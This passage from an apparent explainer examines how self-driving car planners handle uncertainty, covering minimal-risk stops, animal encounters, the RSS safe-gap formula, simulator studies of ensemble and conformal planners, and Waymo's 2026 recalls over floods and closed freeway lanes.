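A car will often need to combine these responses. If a remote helper takes ten seconds to answer, a car travelling at 25 metres per second will cover 250 metres, so it should slow down before it asks. It also needs to reroute or pull over early, because a car that waits until hail has blocked its cameras may be unable to find the shoulder. The EU rules therefore require the system to anticipate when it will leave its domain, and to monitor conditions such as rain, snow, fog, light and lane markings.

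If the car reaches the edge of its domain anyway, it must bring itself to a *minimal risk condition*, which the EU rules define as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. While stopping, it should aim to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared unless something has failed severely. Stopping from 25 metres per second at that rate takes about 78 metres and six seconds. On the hail-covered road, the tyres could provide only about 2.9 metres per second squared, so stopping would take at least 106 metres.

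The term "minimal risk condition" suggests a lower risk than its definition requires. The British standards body BSI first defined it, in *Minimal risk condition* (2020), as a state in which the likelihood of a collision is minimised. Five months later, BSI revised the definition to a stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when the car can't complete its trip. An amendment to the draft UN rules, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), uses the more modest term "mitigated risk condition". The draft regulation was submitted on 28 July. According to a later notice from the United Nations (2026), it will count as adopted unless objections prevent this within six months of the notice.

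The UN's proposed guidance does not specify where the car should stop. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lists stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot as possible outcomes. These outcomes carry very different risks, and a car stopped in a freeway lane may be in more danger than one still moving slowly.

A brief glitch shouldn't trigger a stop. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which adds rules for automated parking, covers a car that only appears to have left its domain, for instance because its position estimate was briefly wrong. The car may continue as soon as it has confirmed that it is still inside. After a minimal-risk stop, the 2022 rules let a vehicle move off only when its own checks or a human operator has confirmed that the cause is gone.

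### Animals in the road

A large animal in the road forces the planner to choose between braking and steering. Such encounters are rare on any one trip but common across a country. AAA Foundation's *Crashes Involving Animals* (2026) cites an estimate of 350,000 police-reported crashes involving deer and other large animals in the United States in 2017, with 42,000 injuries and 300 deaths.

Human drivers are commonly advised to brake and stay in their lane. In *Watch for Deer all Year* (2018), the Michigan Office of Highway Safety Planning tells them to brake firmly even if they are going to hit the deer. It says most deaths and injuries in deer crashes occur when drivers leave their lane and hit another vehicle or a fixed object, such as a tree. An older US study, reported in Claims Journal's *Texas Leads Nation in Fatal Crashes with Animals* (2004), found that overturning or a second collision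 with a fixed object caused the death in a third of the fatal crashes it examined.

The two figures differ, partly because they count different things, but both support caution about swerving. Neither shows how often swerving succeeds, because crash statistics leave out drivers who swerve around a deer without crashing.

Physics favours swerving more than the advice suggests. At 25 metres per second on a dry road, a car needs about 46 metres to stop once its brakes take hold, but about 27 metres to move 2 metres sideways and straighten up using all its grip. On the hail-covered road, it needs about 106 metres to stop and 41 metres to swerve. These figures treat the car as a point that can move sideways instantly, so a real car would need more room to swerve.

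When a deer runs into the road, a self-driving car has an advantage over a startled driver because it can monitor the next lane continuously and may already know it is empty. But if the car uses all its grip to steer, it has none left for braking, and if it has overestimated the grip, it may slide into roadside trees. The deer may also run the same way. Braking in the lane is therefore a sensible default, and the car should swerve only when it has confirmed that there is free space and enough grip.

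Slowing early makes this choice easier. Below about 15 metres per second on the dry road, or 10 on the hail-covered one, the car needs less room to stop than to move 2 metres sideways. At those speeds, staying in the lane is usually better on both counts.

Advice written for deer may not suit larger animals such as moose and horses, because a car's bonnet may knock away their legs and bring the body into the windscreen. If the car can't tell whether a shape is a deer or a person, the planner should allow for a person. Hitting a person could do much more harm, which justifies harder braking.

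Michigan's leaflet also warns that deer often travel in groups, so a driver who sees one should slow down. A planner that responds only to the objects it has detected might speed up as soon as the first deer has left the road. Suppose it stays at 10 metres per second for another 100 metres before returning to 20. That adds about five seconds, worth 11 cents for the same four people. Michigan puts the average insurance claim for a deer crash at $4,300. Even counting only that claim, the delay is worthwhile if it prevents a crash more than once in about 39,000 times.

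Traffic behind the car affects how hard it should brake. Suppose a human driver is following 15 metres behind at 25 metres per second and takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the self-driving car brakes at 7 metres per second squared and the follower then brakes equally hard, the follower needs a gap of 37.5 metres to avoid a collision. With a gap of 15 metres, the follower will hit the car at a relative speed of about 10 metres per second. If the self-driving car brakes at 3 metres per second squared and the follower still brakes at 7, a gap of about 6 metres is enough.

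The car should start braking early and gently for a distant deer. If a child is a short distance ahead, it should brake as hard as it can, even at the risk of being hit from behind, because a collision between two cars is likely to do less harm than hitting the child.

The calculation so far leaves out harm to the animal itself. In May 2026, an expert from Sentient Futures proposed that the UN rules include animals in their definition of other road users. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the other experts noted that the draft already described animal behaviours as specifically as those of pedestrians and cyclists. Some asked whether the change would require cars to respond to insects. The experts agreed to discuss the proposal further in July.

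### A formula for a safe gap

A self-driving car can't control how closely others follow it, but it can control its distance from the vehicle ahead. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who worked at the driving-systems company Mobileye, give a formula for that distance in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Their model, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), expresses ordinary rules of careful driving mathematically. One rule is to avoid a crash if the car can do so without causing another, which would let the car swerve around a deer into an empty lane but not an occupied one.

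For two vehicles travelling in the same direction, the minimum distance is:

d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² ÷ (2b_r) − v_f² ÷ (2b_f)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front vehicles, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers in that time if it accelerates at its maximum rate, a. The third term is its braking distance at b_r, the weakest braking it can rely on. The last term is the front vehicle's braking distance at b_f, its assumed maximum braking rate. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

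The safety proof follows from this worst case. Whenever the gap becomes shorter than d_min, the car has ρ seconds to respond and must then brake at b_r or harder until the gap is safe again. The rear car can't hit the front vehicle because the formula already allows for the front vehicle braking at b_f in the meantime. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) notes that the required braking can be quite harsh for passengers.

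Even a mathematical guarantee needs checking. Koopman and colleagues found an error in the original proof, which compares only where the two vehicles come to rest. Suppose both are travelling at 25 metres per second, and the rear car can brake at 1g (the acceleration due to gravity) while the front one can brake at only 0.3g. The formula gives a minimum distance of zero, because the rear car would stop well short of the front one's final position. But with no gap between them, the rear car would hit the front one before slowing enough to avoid it. Their corrected formula requires a gap of 1.4 metres, so the error is small in this example.

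The larger problem is choosing the braking limits. Koopman and colleagues calculated safe gaps for two vehicles at 25 metres per second, with a half-second response time and a maximum acceleration of 0.3g:

| Weakest braking of the rear car | Hardest braking of the front vehicle | Safe gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6g | 1g | About 40 metres |
| 0.3g | 1g | 100 metres |
| 0.05g, on ice | 1g | 695 metres |
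| 0.3g | 0.3g | 26 metres |

The last row shows that a slippery road doesn't necessarily require a huge gap if both vehicles slide equally. The danger arises when the rear car has less grip than the front vehicle, for example when the front vehicle brakes on a cleared strip while the rear car's tyres are on ice just beside it. A car can't rule this out by measuring the road's average grip.

A storm can break several of the model's other assumptions at once. The front vehicle may hit a fallen tree and stop faster than its brakes could stop it. It may also swerve and reveal a stationary car just beyond it, which the original gap was not meant to allow for. The single-lane proof also assumes that nothing else enters the scene, which *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* calls the "no comet" condition. A running deer would violate it. Spray may make the sensors misjudge the gap or take longer to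 detect the front vehicle's braking.

In poor visibility, the car may be unable to check the gap. If it needs a gap of 100 metres in the storm but its sensors work reliably for only 60, a vehicle may be dangerously close before the car detects it. The formula can't account for an undetected vehicle, so the planner should assume that something stationary may lie just beyond its view. This again limits the car to 16 metres per second on the hail-covered road.

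A car designed with pessimistic values for everything would be almost useless in good weather. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors point out that if b_f were infinite, the car would have to treat every moving vehicle ahead as if it were standing still. They suggest different values for wet, icy and snowy roads, and want regulators to help set them.

Koopman and his co-authors propose dividing the operational design domain into many smaller sets of conditions, each with its own limits on grip, slope and other factors, and its own provably safe gap. The car would switch between sets as its evidence changed. The proofs would hold within each set, but the car could still choose the wrong one, for instance by treating a hail-covered road as merely wet. Intel supported their research while it was using RSS in its own test cars.

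One suggested default for conditions that engineers haven't yet studied in detail is to drive very cautiously, for example below 20 km/h. Even with a friction coefficient of 0.3, a car at that speed could stop in about 11 metres. Such a low speed would suit a city street better than a freeway, where a driver approaching from behind might be travelling five times as fast.

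## Do planners that act on uncertainty drive better in tests?

The previous section's case for slowing down relied on arithmetic with invented numbers. Researchers have also built planners that act on uncertainty and compared them with planners that ignore it. The planners that act on uncertainty usually crashed less often. But almost all of the driving was in simulators, and the researchers designed the unfamiliar situations themselves, so the tests included nothing like a first hailstorm.

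### The path with the best worst score

Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, introduced a method called *robust imitative planning*. It starts with a model that learns from an expert's driving how probable it is that the expert would take a given path in a given scene. The method trains several such models as an ensemble and then plans as follows:

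1. The planner proposes a path towards the destination.
2. Each model scores the path by the logarithm of the probability that the expert would drive it.
3. The planner keeps only the lowest score.
4. It adjusts the path to raise that lowest score, and repeats the process until it finds no further improvement.

The rule is:

chosen path = the path y for which the smallest of log q₁(y), …, log q_K(y) is largest

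Here q₁(y) is the probability that the first model gives to path y, and K is the number of models. A separate term favours paths that end near the destination.

Suppose three models score a sharp left turn 9, 8 and 1 out of 10, and a gentler one 5, 5 and 5. A planner that used only the first model's scores, or the average of all three, would choose the sharp turn. A planner that used the worst score would choose the gentler turn, because the third model rates the sharp turn as something an expert would hardly ever do.

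Filos and colleagues trained their models in the CARLA simulator on one town with no hills, roundabouts or oddly angled turns. They then tested the models ten times on each of 27 routes, which either had these features or were in a busy town. A trip succeeded only if the car reached its destination without a collision or traffic violation.

| Planner | Odd turns | Busy town | Hills | Roundabouts |
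|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 74% | 47% | 70% | 20% |
| Ensemble, best score counts | 69% | 51% | 75% | 6% |
| Ensemble, average score counts | 84% | 65% | 98% | 38% |
| Ensemble, worst score counts | 87% | 63% | 88% | 42% |

The optimistic planner in the second row also used an ensemble, but it did worse on roundabouts than a single model. So the gain came from how the planner handled disagreement, not just from having more models. Averaging the models' scores worked about as well as taking the worst one. The scores are logarithms, so a path that one model gives almost no probability gets a very low score from that model, which also lowers the average.

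Even the best planner failed on most roundabout trips. Better perception alone would not have fixed this, because a rival system that received the exact state of the scene from the simulator failed on every roundabout, though it completed 65% of trips in the busy town. Filos and colleagues didn't report travel times, so their results don't show how much delay the caution caused.

They also used recordings of real drives in Boston and Singapore. In Boston, the worst-score planner's path was on average 3.29 metres from the human driver's, compared with 3.64 metres for a single model. But this was an open-loop test, and the researchers could not ensure that the scenes were unfamiliar.

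In a separate experiment, Filos and colleagues tested whether disagreement could warn of a crash. For each planner, they collected 50 simulated scenes that ended in a crash and checked the uncertainty four seconds before the crash. Disagreement within the ensemble was a useful warning, but the single model's own score was not. This evidence is valuable because the roads were unlike the training data, though it doesn't show how often the models would disagree on an ordinary street.

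An adaptive version of the planner hands control to an expert when its models' disagreement exceeds a threshold, and the models then learn from what the expert did. On the hardest routes, the success rate rose with the number of demonstrations. The expert was the simulator's autopilot, which, unlike a person, is always available. Filos and colleagues also warn that the updated models can lose what they learned earlier and may need many demonstrations.

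*Mimir* (2025), which presents a different end-to-end planner, criticizes such ensembles for the resources they take to deploy. One way to reduce those resources is to share most of the network, as *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) does with several output branches.

### Allowing for wrong predictions

The ensemble in robust imitative planning judges the car's own path. The one that Zhou and colleagues built in 2022 predicts the paths of other vehicles. Their planner generates ten candidate paths and gives each a cost for jerky motion, time taken and distance from the intended route. If a path would hit a vehicle's predicted position, its cost is infinite. The planner then applies this rule:

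chosen path = the path whose highest cost under any of the n prediction models is lowest

If even one model predicts a collision, the planner rejects the path. If all the models agree, it drives much as it would with one model. In one test, another vehicle finished a right turn and then unexpectedly turned left. A single model can miss such a manoeuvre, but the ensemble's predictions varied enough to cover most of it.

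The test was a left turn across traffic in CARLA, where the other vehicles ignored the traffic lights. Their starting positions and destinations were random, which produced some common arrangements and many rare ones. The share of plans that led to a collision fell from 1.91% with one prediction model to 0.35% with ten. In the tenth of cases with the most training data, using ten models lowered the average planned speed by only 2%, from 6.38 to 6.27 metres per second, so most of the slowdown happened where data was scarcer.

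However, Zhou and colleagues tested the planner on reconstructions of the cases the models had learned from, so the results show how it copes with scarce data but not with a complete lack of it.

It is also unclear how much the uncertainty estimate contributed. Using two models instead of one cut the share of plans that led to a collision to 0.77%, although the better of the two predictions was on average only 0.3% closer to the truth than the single model's. Predictions may have improved more than that in rare cases. But some of the benefit may have come from leaving more room, which a planner can do without estimating uncertainty. The study did not include such a planner for comparison.

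### Caution that changes with the case

The same research group made that comparison a year later. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamically Conservative Self-Driving Planner for Long-Tail Cases*, describe a planner that works in four steps:

1. It generates ten options: nine curves with different speeds and sideways positions, and stopping as soon as possible.
2. Several models, each trained on a different random resample of the data, simulate what nearby vehicles might do next.
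3. For each option and each model, the planner adds up penalties for jerky driving, straying from the route and missing a target speed of 30 km/h. A collision costs 500 points.
4. It takes the worst total for each option and chooses the option whose worst total is best.

Where data is plentiful, the models' predictions agree and the planner usually picks a fast option. Where data is scarce, at least one model is likely to predict a collision for the fast options, so the planner slows down or stops. The researchers call their measure of this risk the "long-tail rate" and treat a high rate as a sign that a safety-critical event is more likely. The rate is a pessimistic forecast of the score, so it can't be used directly as the probability p in the earlier cost rule.

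The test used 300 versions of a left turn, each run 50 times. The researchers controlled how much training data the planner received for each version, and for some it received none. They compared it with planners whose caution never changed. These ranged from the least cautious, which relied on a single model's forecast, to the most cautious, which avoided every place that another vehicle could physically reach.

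| Planner | Safe runs, all cases | Safe runs, rare cases | Average speed, all cases | Average speed, rare cases | Average speed, typical cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least cautious | 96.57% | 93.97% | 4.95 m/s | 4.56 m/s | 5.25 m/s |
| Most cautious | 100% | 100% | 1.02 m/s | 0.80 m/s | 2.85 m/s |
| Caution varies | 100% | 100% | 3.95 m/s | 1.57 m/s | 4.95 m/s |

The variable planner was as safe as the most cautious one and drove almost four times as fast. Planners with fixed, intermediate levels of caution became safer only by driving more slowly. The uncertainty estimate also passed a direct check, since the pessimistic forecast was below the actual score in every case and close to it in the familiar ones.

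The overall speeds should be averages of the speeds in rare and typical cases, but they imply that about 30% of cases were rare for the variable planner and 89% for the most cautious one, perhaps because the researchers divided the cases separately for each planner. They describe safety as a non-collision rate, so a car that stopped and never completed its turn may have counted as safe.

The least cautious planner had an unsafe result in about one turn in 29, which would be far too high a rate on a real road and left plenty of room for improvement. The unseen cases were new arrangements of ordinary vehicles at one junction. Neither of the group's planners had to find those vehicles in sensor data, so the tests couldn't show what either would do if perception labelled a kangaroo as a parked car.

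### Keeping clear of conformal regions

Instead of considering the worst of several forecasts, a planner can surround one forecast with a conformal region and stay outside it. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022) presents an early planner of this kind. At each future step, the planned path must satisfy:

distance to the pedestrian's predicted position ≥ safety distance + C

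Here C is the radius of the conformal region, which usually grows for predictions further ahead. To keep its distance throughout at least 95% of 30-step trips, the planner can allow a miss rate of only 5% ÷ 30, or about 0.17%, at each step. With the study's 1,500 calibration examples, the usual procedure then sets C to the second-largest error among them. Such wide regions can force long detours or leave no path. The planner limits this problem by recalculating its path at every step, as the pedestrians get closer and the predictions improve.

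The 95% guarantee holds if a suitable path exists at every step and the pedestrians behave as they did in the calibration data. In 100 CARLA runs through a junction with four pedestrians, the car came too close once, while the guarantee would have allowed five such failures.

But the tested planner differed slightly from the one in the proof. The researchers used the smallest radius they had found for each prediction length, and let the planner relax the distance rule because its model of the car didn't match the simulator's. They also didn't run any CARLA trips without the regions, so the result doesn't show how many failures the regions prevented.

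Later work focuses on the assumption that people will behave as they did in the calibration data. Rahaman and Deshmukh adjust the regions during the drive. Their planner measures an indicator of current conditions, such as traffic density. A generative model then produces hundreds of artificial prediction errors typical of those conditions, and the planner calculates the regions' radius from them, adding a margin in case they are unrealistic.

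They tested this in a simple two-lane simulation with two moving obstacles, under ten sets of conditions, five of which the generative model had not seen. When the planner could not revise its path, the original method often led to collisions because its regions came from a single set of conditions. Replanning prevented many of these collisions, even when the regions missed the obstacles' true positions. With the safety margin, the new method was almost perfectly safe and met its 90% target for the regions in all ten sets.

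However, most of the unseen conditions lay between ones the model had seen, and handling those is much easier than going from dry roads to hail. Using the planner also requires knowing which sign to measure. Each update took up to half a second, and a car at 45 mph travels about 10 metres in that time.

A planner's caution can also make its calibration data out of date. If a car learns how others behave while it is driving assertively, they may behave differently once it starts leaving wide gaps, by moving into the gaps or no longer yielding. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) tests this with simulated agents that react to one another. In a test with two agents, one used conformal regions calibrated on earlier runs without such caution. The regions were meant to miss the other agent's path up to 15% of the time, but they were so large that they missed it only 0.3% of the time. Some runs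 ended in deadlock, and only 90.5% succeeded.

When three agents all used conformal regions, the regions were instead not cautious enough. They missed 40.4% of the time, against a target of 10%. So an engineer can't assume that a planner calibrated once will at least err on the side of caution.

The study's remedy is to run the planner, collect new data, recalibrate and repeat. The regions must eventually settle if each change in them causes a smaller change in the next round, such as one half the size. This condition isn't guaranteed to hold in real traffic. In the three-agent test, the regions seemed to settle after four rounds but began to change again if the process continued. Retraining the prediction model in each round worked better, with no collisions and a 97% success rate. On a public road, though, every round would mean driving with regions already known to be wrong.

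### End-to-end models

Conformal planners need a list of road users and predictions of where they will go, which an end-to-end model may not provide. In *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Wintel, Høeg and colleagues (2025) instead estimate uncertainty from the planned paths. Their model uses camera and lidar data to generate 128 possible paths for the next two seconds. The car brakes towards a stop if the variance in the speeds these paths require is above 0.4, which is a standard deviation of only about 0.6 metres per second.

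They tested the rule in closed loop on two CARLA benchmarks. LAV uses two towns not seen in training, while Longest6 uses the training towns but with heavier traffic. The driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and violations.

| Benchmark | Braking rule | Driving score | Vehicle collisions per km | Route completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAV | Off | 76.4 | 0.37 | 98.7% |
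| LAV | On | 78.1 | 0.32 | 98.9% |
| Longest6 | Off | 62.6 | 1.10 | 91.8% |
| Longest6 | On | 61.9 | 1.02 | 90.1% |

On Longest6, the car hit fewer vehicles but ran out of time more often, so its score fell slightly. The gain on LAV is also uncertain. Each score is an average of 27 runs, with a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points. Even if the runs were independent, a difference of 1.7 points or more would arise by chance about one time in six.

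Wintel and colleagues also tried driving slower all the time. On LAV, the larger of two fixed speed reductions, 1 km/h, raised the score about as much as the braking rule did but caused more timeouts. This suggests that the rule brakes at better moments, but the same noise affects this comparison. They also report that the variance exceeded 0.4 in fewer than 0.001% of about 700,000 frames on Longest6, or fewer than seven frames. A rule that acted so rarely could hardly have changed the collision rate, so either the percentage is a misprint or the differences on that benchmark are mostly chance.

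The researchers examined the 100 most uncertain moments in one set of runs. Of these, 83 involved other road users, often at junctions or during lane changes. Seven included a collision and nine more included other unsafe driving, but most passed without obvious trouble. The model also failed to anticipate some dangerous situations, possibly because its training data covered them poorly. All 128 paths come from one trained model, so they can all miss the same dangers. Their spread also mixes epistemic uncertainty with aleatoric uncertainty, such as whether another driver will yield.

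In *SUPER-AD*, Ryu, Yu and colleagues (2025) deliberately use only aleatoric uncertainty. Their camera-based end-to-end planner maps where the car can drive and how uncertain each point on the map is. This could help when a lane edge is blurred, but it isn't designed to detect when the whole scene is unlike the planner's training data.

### How much safety a delay buys

A car can avoid most collisions by hardly moving, so a planner's safety record means little unless we also know how much time it loses. The table compares planners from three of the studies with versions that ignored uncertainty, run in the same tests. The extra time comes from the reported speeds or travel times. The middle columns count plans that led to a collision for the 2022 planner and runs that were not safe for the 2023 planner.

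| Planner | Failures per 1,000, ignoring uncertainty | Failures per 1,000, allowing for it | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 planner, 2 models | 19 | 8 | 3% |
| 2022 planner, 10 models | 19 | 3.5 | 22% |
| 2023 planner, 2 models | 34 | 8 | 8% |
| 2023 planner, 5 models | 34 | 0 | 25% |
| 2023 planner, 20 models | 34 | 0 | 55% |
| Avoiding everywhere others could reach | 34 | 0 | 386% |
| Conformal, two agents, calibrated once | 430 | 0 | 25% |
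| Conformal, two agents, recalibrated | 430 | 5 | 9% |

Making the planner more cautious by adding a second model removed 60% of the failures in the 2022 test and 77% in the 2023 test. The car took 3% and 8% longer, respectively. Further models brought less benefit. In the 2023 test, going from five models to 20 made the car slower without any measurable gain in safety.

This follows from the worst-case rule. Adding a model to an ensemble can make the worst forecast worse but never better, so the planner tends to become more cautious with each added model, whether or not the extra doubt is justified. The number of models therefore indirectly sets the planner's level of caution. An ensemble of five was the smallest tested that had no failures in those 300 cases, and a different set of cases might need more models.

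The delay needed to prevent each failure in these simulators also can't be assumed to apply on a real road. In the 2023 test, using five models instead of two would prevent eight failures in 1,000 left turns. It would add about 1.7 seconds per turn, assuming each turn is 50 metres long, or less than four minutes of delay for each failure prevented. If the car already failed 10,000 times less often, and the extra caution removed the same share of failures, preventing each one would add about 600 hours of delay.

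## What happened when deployed cars met floods, closed freeways and glare?

The evidence from deployed cars consists mostly of failures that came to a regulator's attention, because researchers can't repeat exactly the same situation on a public road. In simulation, they can run the same left turn 50 times with a planner's caution switched on or off.

A US manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA, with a description of the defect, a chronology and a remedy. When Waymo recalls its robotaxis, the cars seldom need to go to a workshop, because the company owns them and can change their software remotely or restrict where and when they drive. Waymo writes its own defect reports, which are only a few pages each. They are good evidence of dates, numbers and what the company accepts went wrong, but they give little detail about why the software behaved as it did. For Tesla,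 the main evidence is NHTSA's account of its unfinished investigation.

### Floods

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo defined the defect as the car's tendency, on faster roads, to "slow but not stop in response to detecting a potentially untraversable flooded lane".

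The event took place in San Antonio, Texas, though Waymo didn't name the city in its report or describe what happened to the car afterwards. RTTNews' *Waymo Recalls 3,800 Robotaxis Due To Flood Risk* describes several Waymo cars getting stuck in floodwater there and in Austin, and an empty one washing into a creek.

The car had noticed the hazard and slowed down, much as the National Academies committee recommends when a car can't identify an object. That advice works best when the danger is a collision. In a flood, the danger depends mainly on the depth and flow of the water. A watertight car that weighs 2,200 kilograms and has 8 square metres of floor 15 centimetres above the road will float in water a little over 40 centimetres deep, however slowly it drives in. Its tyres will lose much of their grip in shallower water.

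Moving closer also helps less with a flooded road than with an unidentified object, because muddy water hides the road surface from five metres away as well as from 50. A car could learn more from how far the water comes up other vehicles' wheels, or from a map that shows dips in the road.

The earlier cost rule helps show why stopping makes sense. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that turning round delays four passengers by five minutes and their time is worth $20 an hour each, for a total cost of $6.67. If deep water would destroy a $100,000 car, turning round is worthwhile whenever the chance that the water is too deep exceeds 1 in 15,000, even before counting the danger to the passengers. Slowing down and driving in would take less time but prevent little of the harm.

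It is less certain why the car drove on, because Waymo left the cause section of the form blank. The defect was limited to faster roads, so the software may have avoided stopping where other traffic might hit the car from behind. Uber had a similar concern about needless braking before the Tempe crash. The software may also have estimated that the water was probably shallow, since "potentially untraversable" could mean anything from slight doubt to near certainty.

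On the day of the event, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain (the conditions in which a car may drive itself) of all 3,791 affected cars. It used weather controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This first remedy didn't depend on improving the cars' judgement. Waymo's safety board decided on a recall four days later, and the company filed its report on 6 May, while it was still developing the final remedy. In a letter of 11 May, NHTSA required Waymo to describe that remedy in an amended report.

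Restrictions like these work even if a car can't recognise a flood. But they rely on someone predicting where the water will be, and a blocked drain or burst pipe can flood a road that no forecast marked as risky. The April restrictions also applied only to faster roads.

In a storm on 18 November 2026, Waymo cars stalled in San Francisco, and the company paused its service there. The stalled cars alone don't show that the April restrictions had failed. A car might stall because it drove into water, or because it stopped short of the water and couldn't find a way round, which would be overcautious. Pausing the service was a broader version of the April remedy because it kept cars off every road in the city, including safe ones.

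### Thirteen closed-freeway entries in spring

Waymo's trouble with closed freeways began nine days before the San Antonio flood. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into a planned construction zone on a freeway. Five more cars did so on 19 April. Waymo then restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it identified and responded to closures.

On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. This brought the total to 13. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June it decided to issue a recall. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), amended on 2 July, covers 3,871 cars.

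Waymo says the cars sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. For the Bay Area entries, it joins these two causes with "and/or", so it is unknown how many cars recognised the zone and entered it anyway.

The two causes need different fixes. If a car doesn't recognise the zone, the fault lies in perception, or in the map and closure information the car receives. If the car recognises the zone but enters it to avoid something else, the fault lies in the planner's priorities. Suppose a truck is merging from one side and there is a row of cones on the other. A planner that penalises being near the truck more than crossing the cones will choose the closed lane. It may even rate that lane as the safest place on the road, because the closure has cleared it of traffic.

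Waymo did not name the hazards that its cars were avoiding. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, said the car "started freaking out" as it approached merging lanes (Washington Times, 2026). His account is consistent with the planner entering the closed lane to avoid merging traffic, but a passenger can't see how the software ranked its options.

Twelve of the 13 entries happened on two days. Human drivers also miss signs, but mostly for their own reasons, such as tiredness or a conversation. Cars that run the same software are likely to repeat one another's mistakes when they meet the same cones, so a shared weakness can produce several dangerous events before engineers have examined the first. Shared software also makes it possible to warn the whole fleet after one mistake, if someone notices in time, and in Phoenix eight days passed between the first entry and the next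 five.

### The June remedy

Waymo's June remedy changed its software and its operations. The new software was meant to recognise freeway construction zones better and give them more weight against other hazards. It also made the car slow down when it detected that it *may* be in a construction zone, and improved its response to emergency vehicles there. Waymo also improved how it identified planned closures and let remote helpers do more if a car entered one.

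Waymo's slowing rule is a rare documented example of a robotaxi company instructing its cars to slow down when they merely suspect workers are present. This reduces the danger to any workers before the car is certain they are there, though Waymo didn't state how much its cars slow down.

The rule takes effect only if the car detects that something may be wrong. A car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one will continue at normal speed. Slowing down also may not keep a car out of the work zone, because the first clear sign of the work might appear after the car has passed the cones. The improvements in recognition and priorities are meant to keep cars out of the zone, and the rule makes it less dangerous if one enters anyway.

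Waymo started installing the software on 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June. By 29 June, all its cars capable of driverless operation had the update.

### Eleven more incidents and a ban

Eight closed-lane incidents occurred between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, according to documents for a further recall cited in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). None of the 11 involved a collision or an injury.

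Between the two groups, Waymo had tried again to fix the problem. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the recall notice, which describes a 6 November update to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three cars entered lanes that were coned off for construction.

The dates of the last incidents are not entirely clear. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, described three Waymo cars entering a closed section of Highway 101. The Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates this to 5 November. Either this is the event that Waymo dates to 9 November, or there were two separate groups of three cars and the earlier group was among the eight incidents.

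Another car tried to pass police officers conducting a traffic break on Highway 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, police drive slowly in front of traffic to hold it back, for example so that a crew can clear the road ahead. Rivers writes that the Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. A planner that doesn't recognise the manoeuvre may treat the police cars as slow vehicles that it can pass. A human driver would usually understand that the police are driving slowly to keep anyone from passing.

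The California DMV changed Waymo's permit on 11 November to keep its driverless cars off freeways. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the department acted because the cars kept entering active construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. The ban will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

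Waymo also stopped using freeways outside California. It had offered freeway trips in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Safety problems had by then halted its freeway rides in California twice that year, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

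Waymo filed the recall, which covers 4,488 cars, on 19 November. It was still working on a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), and its cars stayed off freeways in the meantime. Waymo attributed the incidents to unusual circumstances, but people routinely encounter lane closures when driving on freeways. If these closures are unusual for Waymo's software, they are an edge case in Koopman's sense.

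### Did the June remedy fail?

The 11 autumn incidents show that the June remedy didn't stop cars from entering closed lanes. There were 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 incidents in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. These similar counts don't show how much the remedy helped, because Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the first period and the number of closures its cars passed in either period is unknown. The rate per closure fell by about 83% if the cars passed five times as many closures in the autumn, but rose by about 70% if they passed half as many.

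Even less is known about the slowing rule. The cars might have slowed as intended after entering the closed lanes, or their software might not have detected a possible construction zone and they continued at speed. The absence of collisions is consistent with the rule working, but no collisions were reported in the 13 spring entries either. To find out, investigators would need each car's speed before and after it passed the cones, and a record of when its software first detected a possible construction zone.

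Waymo's school bus violations also continued after a software fix. Freeway closures may be harder to prepare for, because their layout can change from one night to the next. A car trained on continuous rows of cones may still misread a row with gaps, or a lane that closes just beyond a bend.

### An officer hidden from view

Waymo filed another recall on 19 November over how its cars behave at intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal reports that the recall came after a collision in which a car followed an officer's directions and then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had completed the software update for this problem on 6 November.

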